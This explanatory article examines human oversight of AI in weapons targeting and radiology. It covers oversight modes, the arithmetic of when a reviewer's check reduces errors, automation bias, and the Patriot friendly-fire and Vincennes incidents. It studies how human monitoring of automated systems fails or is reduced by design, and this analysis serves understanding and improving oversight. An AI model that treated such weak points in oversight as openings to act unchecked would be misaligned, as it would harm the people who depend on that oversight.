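# Human oversight of AI in weapons and medical diagnosis: when it is kept, weakened or left to choice

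## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what a system does and step in when it goes wrong. Armed forces and hospitals both rely on it because they now give AI systems work in which a mistake can kill someone. The arrangements range from an officer who approves every strike to a team that monitors overall figures without reviewing individual cases.

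In the US military, much of this work runs through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the data company Palantir. A computer-vision model, which finds objects in images, marks a possible target in live drone video with a yellow box. An officer selects the box, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one and orders the attack, all in one program, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. At a demonstration described by Al-Monitor (2026), a Pentagon official said that Maven "magically" turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow.

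At Northwestern Medicine, a twelve-hospital system in Illinois, a model drafts a report within seconds of an X-ray. The radiologist then checks the draft against the image, edits it and signs. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed 11,980 X-ray studies that radiologists reported this way. Companies now sell such systems. In a press release from one vendor, DeepHealth (2026), a radiologist at its parent company says a structured report "is already waiting when I open a case".

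Maven and the Northwestern model are both decision-support systems: they recommend, rank or flag, and leave the formal decision to a person.

### Where the person stands

The "loop" is the cycle from observing something to acting on it. A human is in the loop when the system's output takes effect only after a person approves it, as with the officer's order and the radiologist's signature. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when no person reviews the individual decision before or while it takes effect.

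The same product can often run in all three modes. Anduril, a defence company, makes the Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That puts the operator in the loop. If the operator were removed, the human would be out of the loop, but the aircraft and, in principle, the software would be the same.

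Older weapons have such a switch too. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, since 1980. Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that an operator normally controls the gun directly but can turn on an automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track. Palantir presents the degree of automation as the customer's choice. Its UK defence lead told Rozouvan (2026, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*) that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law.

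A medical example is the mammogram-reading software made by Vara, a Berlin company. The software ordinarily runs alongside a radiologist, who decides. In a newly certified mode, it reports the clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Vara says a human stays on the loop even then, because a monitoring system tracks each site's performance and returns the site to full radiologist reading if its performance falls outside set limits. That is a fair description of the programme as a whole, but when the software clears an individual woman's mammogram, nobody has looked at it, so on the definitions used here the human is out of the loop for her result.

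*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone can correct a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results in bulk and retrains or redesigns the system. It adds a compliance layer, in which someone enforces rules and contracts. Vara's monitoring is systemic, so it can detect a site that is going wrong but cannot catch one wrongly cleared scan on the day.

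### The Pentagon's categories and the radiologists' ladder

Unlike the loop terms, which classify the person's position, the US military's terms classify the weapon. They come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a sub-type designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only those targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

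Whether a weapon is autonomous therefore depends on whether an operator has selected the specific target or group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. Horowitz, interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes a munition that flies to an area, switches on its sensor and runs images through a classifier until one is identified as a Russian tank. The weapon is autonomous because the operator who launched it chose only a class of target, Russian tanks. A missile that a pilot fires at a radar the pilot believes to be there is semi-autonomous, even though nobody can call it back.

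Some cases fall between the two. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, as members of the group that the commander approved.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is only rough because fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous, though their operators have no control after launch. Horowitz would drop the loop terms for weapons because they suggest continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided weapons lack. In its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not use the phrase "human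 in the loop". Horowitz's objection is a good one for missiles but weaker for target lists and medical scans, where one can usually establish whether a person looked at the particular case before the result took effect.

Vara ranks the functions of AI in radiology. At the lowest level, computer-aided detection (CADe), the software marks a region but does not rate how suspicious it is. These products date from the early 2000s and produced too many false alarms. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) also indicates how suspicious the region is or what type of lesion it shows, and most current breast-imaging AI works at this level. At the highest level, autonomous reading, the software reports the image and no clinician looks at it. IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, was the first autonomous system in diagnostic imaging. Vara describes its own product as the first with European certification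 to report normal screening mammograms autonomously.

Software that drafts medical reports doesn't fit neatly into the categories of human in, on and out of the loop. The a2z-Drafter, which received European certification in November 2026, covers 182 findings on CT scans and supplies material for a draft report, which goes far beyond marking an image. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI, states that the physician reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis, which would keep a human in the loop even if the software did nearly all of the writing.

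### How a model learns, and what its error rates mean

Most of these systems learn from a large set of images that people have labelled, with answers such as "tank" or "collapsed lung". The model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. (The Northwestern model has about 211 million.) A training program runs an image through the formula, measures how far the result is from the person's answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. It does this repeatedly across the whole set. Nobody writes a rule for what a collapsed lung looks like. The finished model reflects the answers people gave, including their mistakes, on the kinds of images they labelled.

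A trained classifier usually returns a score rather than a yes or a no, so someone has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which a score counts as a yes. In cancer screening, a low threshold misses fewer tumours but sends more healthy women for further tests, and a high threshold does the reverse. A weapon that searches for tanks involves the same trade-off, but a false alarm may be a tractor with a farmer in it. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind does.

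Two figures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Northwestern supplies real counts. For eleven weeks in 2024 its system screened X-rays for urgent, unexpected pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung, and it did so silently, without showing its alerts to clinicians. The flags came from the draft reports instead of a bare score, but the arithmetic is the same. Huang and colleagues give the totals, and subtraction fills in the rest:

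| | Urgent pneumothorax | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 54 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 97,564 | 97,573 |
| Total | 33 | 97,618 | 97,651 |

Sensitivity is 24 out of 33, or 72.7%, and specificity is 97,564 out of 97,618, or 99.9%. Even so, fewer than a third of the flags were correct. That share slightly understates the system's performance, since 32 of the 54 false alarms did show a pneumothorax, just not one that met the study's criteria. Only about one X-ray in 3,000 had a pneumothorax that met them, and when a condition is that rare, even a tiny error rate among patients without it produces more false alarms than there are true cases. If one patient in ten had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would make more than 99% of the flags correct.

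Low prevalence also makes overall accuracy a nearly useless measure. The system got 63 X-rays wrong, while a system that never flagged anything would have got only 33 wrong but missed every patient who needed help.

A human reviewer who rechecked all the X-rays the system left unflagged would find one missed case in roughly 10,800. Breast screening is less extreme, but Vara says around 97% of mammograms are normal, and argues from this that radiologists should not have to read them all. The reviewer's work consists almost entirely of agreeing with the machine, even when the cases include a serious mistake.

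### Four states of oversight

A person's position relative to the loop does not determine whether their oversight works. Oversight can be required and carried out in practice, required but only nominal, deliberately reduced, or voluntary.

Human oversight is required and real when someone has to review the output and has the time, information, skill and authority to change it. Northwestern's review of draft X-ray reports seems to meet this standard. Radiologists there typically made about three word changes for every ten words of draft on chest X-rays, and about six on other X-rays. Their average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, too small a drop to suggest that they were signing drafts unread. The edits are imperfect evidence, since many may have changed only the wording. But colleagues who rated a sample of the reports, without knowing which ones had started from a draft, found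 no difference in clinical accuracy.

Nominal oversight can look identical to real oversight on paper because the rule still calls for a reviewer, but the reviewer gets too little of what the job needs. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. One of Palantir's examples shows how hard nominal oversight can be to recognise from outside. The platform sends a targeting message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and a company representative told Rozouvan that the pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot is a human in the loop by any definition, but whether the check is real depends on what the pilot knows about the target and how much time there is to question it.

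An institution reduces oversight by design when it openly decides that people will review less. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes humans initiating actions now and future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a planned move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine a future option.

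Human review is voluntary when the rules do not require it but the user keeps it anyway. A clinic that buys Vara's software, in a programme whose guidelines allow mammograms the software labels normal to go unread, can still have its radiologists read every one. The Altius operator's final say is only partly voluntary, because US policy does not require a human in the loop but fielding a weapon in an autonomous mode can require a further senior review. Voluntary checks may be as careful as compulsory ones, but they are easier to drop when staff are short or the enemy is close.

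### What "after training" means

The phrase has two senses, one for the model and one for the people who use it.

Developers compare a model's outputs with human answers during training, but the comparison stops once they fix the parameters and release the model. The people who labelled the images do not see what it produces in a new hospital or on a new front, where conditions may also change. Vara lists new scanners, sites that work differently and screening programmes that have begun to invite other age groups, any of which can cause drift, a change in performance after deployment. A wrong output looks just like a right one, so it goes unnoticed unless a reviewer spots it or someone collects the outcomes later. Northwestern could count its nine missed cases only because it had logged the model's outputs and compared them with the radiologists' final reports.

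A person who reviews a model's output at the point of use does work similar to that of the people who labelled its training data. But the reviewer starts from the model's draft, which the radiologists who wrote the training reports didn't have.

The operators' formal training also ends. The US Army is preparing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who will operate Maven, and its training lead said the system was "being fielded so fast" that instruction had to come as quickly as possible (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Eight hours is enough to learn the screens, but operators learn how far to trust the software afterwards, from months of use in which it is mostly right. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it failed to flag, can set in during those months.

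Some of that growing trust is reasonable. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI-written preliminary reports and 73.3% of those by radiologists. But reports accepted at similar rates can still contain different mistakes, and years of checking colleagues' work may not prepare a doctor well for the errors that only the software makes.

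## What a human check adds, and why it often adds less than expected

A reviewer can change the error rate in two directions, by correcting the machine's mistakes and by reversing outputs that were right. The balance depends on the machine's error rate (p), the catch rate (c), which is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate (o), which is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly reverses. For a yes-or-no output:

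error rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)o

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review lowers the total only if the reviewer catches more errors than they add, which means pc > (1 − p)o.

Suppose a system gets 2% of cases wrong and its reviewer wrongly reverses 1% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the system makes 200 errors and the reviewer adds 98 (1% of the other 9,800). The reviewer must therefore catch 98 of the system's 200 errors, or 49%, to keep the total from rising. A reviewer who catches 80% of them lowers the overall error rate from 2% to 1.38%, a reduction of less than a third.

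If the false override rate stays at 1%, the bar rises as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Machine errors in 10,000 cases | Errors the reviewer adds | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 95 | 19% |
| 2% | 200 | 98 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 50 | about 100 | 199%, which is impossible |

In the last row, even a reviewer who caught all 50 errors would roughly double the error rate. The reviewer could still help by overruling the machine less often. Someone who catches 80% of the errors would leave the error rate unchanged at a false override rate of about 0.4%. But people who become reluctant to overrule a machine also tend to let more of its errors through.

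Outperforming the machine alone is also a modest standard. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the second, the person spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, which they call synergy, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The break-even formula compares the pair only with the machine, so a pair could pass that test and still do worse than a good doctor working alone.

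### What a mistake costs, and what a minute costs

The table gives every error equal weight, which is rarely right. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second test. If an uncorrected machine error does k times as much harm as a false override, review helps when k × pc is greater than (1 − p)o. If k is 20 for the machine that errs in 0.5% of cases, a check that looked hopeless becomes easy to justify, because the reviewer needs to catch only about 10% of the machine's errors.

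The weights reverse when the machine has raised an alarm, because its possible error is now a false alarm and the reviewer's is dismissing a real disease. About 70% of Northwestern's pneumothorax flags failed to meet the study's criteria, so suppose that 70% of alarms are false and that missing a real case is still 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. Reviewers who dismiss 80% of the false alarms then do net good only if they wrongly dismiss fewer than about 9% of the real cases. A hospital should therefore do this calculation separately for "normal" and "suspicious" results. Armed forces have the same problem with different weights, since a wrong veto may mean a missed opportunity if it stops a planned strike, or the loss of a ship if it stops the ship's defensive fire.

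Checking also takes up the reviewer's time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search for an error that may or may not be there. In the main example, an error takes 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through and 10 minutes to fix if it is caught, so catching it saves 590 minutes. A checker needs five minutes on average to find an error that is present, so each minute of looking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it. The first minute therefore saves more time than it takes, on average, only if the chance that the draft contains an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

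A checker who knows the machine's error rate keeps looking until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%. So 0.85% of finished drafts contain an error, whether the machine gets 2% or 20% of its drafts wrong. A better machine makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate drops below 0.85% and the checker stops checking.

Those costs suit office work. If a missed error costs a hundred times as much, as one might assume for a missed cancer, the threshold falls to about one in 12,000. An institution that wanted to stop checking would also need evidence that the machine met the threshold. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident of this would take 352 checked drafts in a row without an error for the 0.85% threshold. The same method gives about 36,000 drafts for one in 12,000.

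Lijo's model leaves out false overrides, and its exact numbers depend on an assumption about how quickly people find errors. Under other assumptions, it still predicts that people who overestimate the machine check as much or less, and let through as many errors or more. In the example, if the machine errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, a checker who believes it is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A checker who underestimates the machine by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This supports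 the logic of Lijo's model but isn't evidence about people.

All this assumes that reviewers have as much time as they need. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), they do only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available hours. Beyond that point, reviewers have to skip some outputs or skim all of them, and they catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose a hospital's software makes 20 errors in 1,000 scans and overwork cuts the share that staff catch from 80% to 40%. Staff then miss 12 errors instead of 4, but a manager who sees only that the number caught fell from 16 to 8 might conclude that the software had improved. *Flow-by-Flow* cites some real-world evidence that time pressure weakens review. Patent examiners get fewer hours per application after certain promotions, and research found that they then searched less and granted more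 patents, which were less likely to be valid.

### A reviewer who has already seen the answer

A reviewer's catch rate depends on what the reviewer sees first as well as on skill. In an invented example, an AI misses 60 cancers in a screening programme. A radiologist who read the same mammograms without the AI would catch 80% of those cancers, leaving 12. If the AI's "normal" label leads the same radiologist to look less carefully and the catch rate falls to 40%, 36 remain, three times as many.

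If a hospital tests its radiologists without the software and multiplies their miss rate by the software's, it assumes that the two fail independently. That is probably too optimistic, even if the software's label doesn't influence the radiologists, because some cancers, such as a faint tumour behind dense tissue, are hard for both software and people to spot. A radiologist who catches 90% of all cancers may therefore catch a much smaller share of the ones the software has missed.

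The influence of the label is a case of automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a vehicle that the software has misidentified. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert, and acted on alerts that were wrong. They also made far fewer prescribing errors when the alerts were correct, so a system that introduces new mistakes can still be worth using.

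Part of the explanation is anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgment. A radiologist who sees the label "normal" before examining the image already has an answer and needs a reason to change it. People tend to give too much weight to evidence that fits what they already believe, so the radiologist more easily dismisses an ambiguous shadow and stops looking once the image seems to match the label.

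*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review of medical AI, reports that this effect is strongest when the machine calls a case normal. This is a problem for screening, where the machine labels nearly every case normal, including any cancer it misses. Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In a mammogram study cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46%. *Augmentation or erosion?* also says generative models might worsen the effect, because their fluent prose can sound more confident than the output warrants, but it found no study that tested this directly.

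### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies volume *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simulated display called the clock test. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. The task was easy, but their performance declined over time. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes this "vigilance decrement" as a gradual loss of readiness to notice and respond.

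A weapon operator on the loop has a job much like watching a radar screen. The comparison with medicine is looser, though AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that vigilance decrement may set in among clinicians whose AI rarely errs. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a radar blip disappears, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target in a still image, are therefore a better guide to radiology and to the review of target images.

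In the best-known of these experiments, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. In breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. If an AI found nine in ten of those cancers, a radiologist reviewing its "normal" results would be looking for a mistake that occurred about once in 3,000 cases.

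Why people miss rare targets matters for the formula. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* suggests that people may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or may stop searching too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. A reviewer who demands stronger evidence will catch fewer of the machine's errors but will also make fewer false overrides, so the net effect could be positive or negative. A reviewer whose mind wanders will also catch fewer errors, probably with a much smaller drop in false overrides.

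As the machine's errors become rarer, reviewers must catch a larger share of them for review to break even, but they tend to catch a smaller share.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that people grow complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. A radiologist with a ringing phone and a queue of scans can most easily save effort on the work the machine nearly always gets right.

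But multitasking can't be the whole explanation. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 papers, only six of them from health care. They found automation bias even when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis in which it was hard to check whether the machine was right. They suspect that mental load is the common factor. The evidence is patchy, since few of the 40 studies reported a statistical test of the bias against a control group. The prescribing experiment is also evidence against their explanation, because neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected its participants' bias errors.

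Lyell and Coiera also found that people made more bias errors with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy went up and down. People plausibly check more after they see a machine fail. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, take the finding to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. This slightly overstates the finding, which compared steady with fluctuating accuracy and doesn't establish what happens when a steady system improves from 95% to 99%. Still, the search experiments give a separate reason to expect reviewers to miss more in that case.

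It can be reasonable to check a reliable machine less, as Lijo's ideal checker does, but it is a mistake when the machine's good record comes from cases unlike the current one. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a system that is usually right, but is given a type of image absent from its training data and reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence. A busy clinician has no obvious reason to question the result. If the software errs on 0.5% of ordinary scans but 5% of scans from a new scanner, a clinician who relies on the usual figure for the new scans underestimates the error rate tenfold.

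### Too much trust and too little

Reviewers also reject correct advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Automation bias lowers the catch rate on cases the machine gets wrong, and algorithm aversion raises the false override rate on cases it gets right. A remedy for one may therefore do nothing for the other or may make it worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine errs in 2% of cases and its reviewers catch half of those errors but wrongly reverse 0.5% of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is 1.49%. A training course then makes the reviewers more sceptical, so that they catch 70% of the errors but wrongly reverse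 1.5% of the correct outputs. The course has reduced automation bias, but the error rate rises to 2.07%, slightly worse than with no review.

Kahn and colleagues looked for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and in 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%.

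These percentages are shares of all the trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. West Point's training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The choice was between friend and foe, so 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

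The figures for algorithm aversion are weaker evidence. Any failure to switch after correct advice was counted as a rejection. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which a cadet's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to reject. The true rate of aversion is probably well below 44%, and the experiment doesn't show whether the cadets were more or less prone to it than the public.

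The cadets did respond to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the adviser, whether AI or human, as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the two figures were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This suggests that at least some people can adjust their trust to a system's record if someone tells them what it is.

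## Weapons that can fire on their own and the operator's power to stop them

An attack with a modern weapon usually has six steps: detecting an object, tracking it, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, firing, and assessing the result. In air defence, machines have long detected and tracked targets. Weapons differ mainly in whether a person or a machine identifies the target, which of them decides to fire, and whether anyone can still stop the attack after that.

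Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two modes. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In both, the radar finds an object and the software classifies it, while the crew adds information from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

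| Weapon | Who identifies the target | Who decides to fire | What can stop the attack after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic mode | Software, with the crew able to check | Operator | Operator can abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Software, with the crew able to check | Software, unless an operator halts it | Operator can abort the missile in flight |
| Phalanx gun, automatic mode | Software | Software | A "hold fire" setting |
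| Fire-and-forget missile | Operator before launch, then the missile's own seeker | Operator | Nothing |
| Loitering munition hunting a class of target | Software | Software, after an operator launches it | Nothing, if nobody can recall it |
| Drone that can finish its attack alone | Operator | Operator | Operator, until the radio link fails |

A loitering munition is a drone that flies around an area until it finds a target to crash into. The table omits Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, because its crews can set it up in different ways. They can set it to fire automatically, but people made every decision in its best-known accident.

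### How long a veto lasts

The time available for a veto is roughly the target's remaining distance divided by its speed. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 83 seconds. If ten arrive together and one operator has to judge each of them, that leaves about eight seconds per missile, before subtracting the time the ship's weapons need to hit them. An operator who then switches the Phalanx gun to automatic approves in advance every shot at anything that meets the gun's criteria, and after that can only let it run or stop it.

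Operators have even less room to intervene when the target is a ballistic missile. Hawley says engaging these missiles is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In this mode, operators can do little to influence the software except turn it on or off.

The operator has usually waited a long time before those few seconds. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The vigilance experiments suggest that the operator will be slow to react when that minute begins. The operator also needs part of the minute to work out what is happening.

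### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen aboard. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its software classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. With about one minute to decide, the battery's crew fired.

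The British board of inquiry, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing failures. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The jet's friend-or-foe transponder, which answers coded radio challenges, was silent, most likely because of a power failure that didn't show in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

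US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be right. The crew had the authority to hold fire but little information that would have given them reason to, which is close to nominal oversight.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the order allowed the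 first available launcher to fire. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker on the final approach, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Central Command's simpler summary, in a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, is that both the battery and the coordination centre above it mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's version, nobody misidentified the jet, because the track on the screen was not the jet. The two versions imply different fixes, since better aircraft recognition would have done little about a false track and an order that also caused the battery to fire.

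US Patriot units made eleven engagements in that campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared those nine missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. The units shot down about one in 20,000 of those flights, yet 18% of their engagements hit friendly jets. That share is high because real targets were so scarce, as with the rare collapsed lungs at Northwestern.

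Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley's 2007 report found that this information never reached crew training. An Army board criticised that training as "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

The proposed remedies mostly gave people more to do. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is less hopeful, arguing in the 2017 paper that people are poor at supervising automation and that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require.

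The Air Force went further and barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That reduced the danger to friendly pilots, but approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

### What Aegis showed aboard the *Vincennes*

People often cite the *Vincennes* disaster as the opposite example, in which a crew overruled a machine that was right. The earlier account that Aegis had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner goes further than the official record. The Department of Defense's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) draws on the ship's data tapes, which show that Aegis accurately recorded an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, flying at about 380 knots near the end,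 and answering the system's challenges only with a Mode III code, the kind that airliners use.

But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Military aircraft can also send Mode III codes, and the crew first entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy". Admiral Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The crew had good data suggesting that the aircraft was not attacking, but no identification from Aegis to accept or reject.

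The idea that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter came from a separate readout that briefly showed a military code. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared with the Iranian air force, but for almost 90 seconds the readout still covered the area near the airfield while the plane flew on. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the two airports were in different time zones and the plane was late.

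The *Vincennes* was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its captain learned of the possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire. Near the end of that time, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the petty officer's own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens that the senior officers watched couldn't show altitude in real time. The captain's air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a smaller display directly in front, but didn't look at it, and later explained, "I reacted to people". The captain turned the firing key, and all of the roughly 290 people on the airliner died. Twenty-five minutes later, the ship was still wrongly reporting that it had shot down an F-14.

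Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the plane was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been the only source of information.

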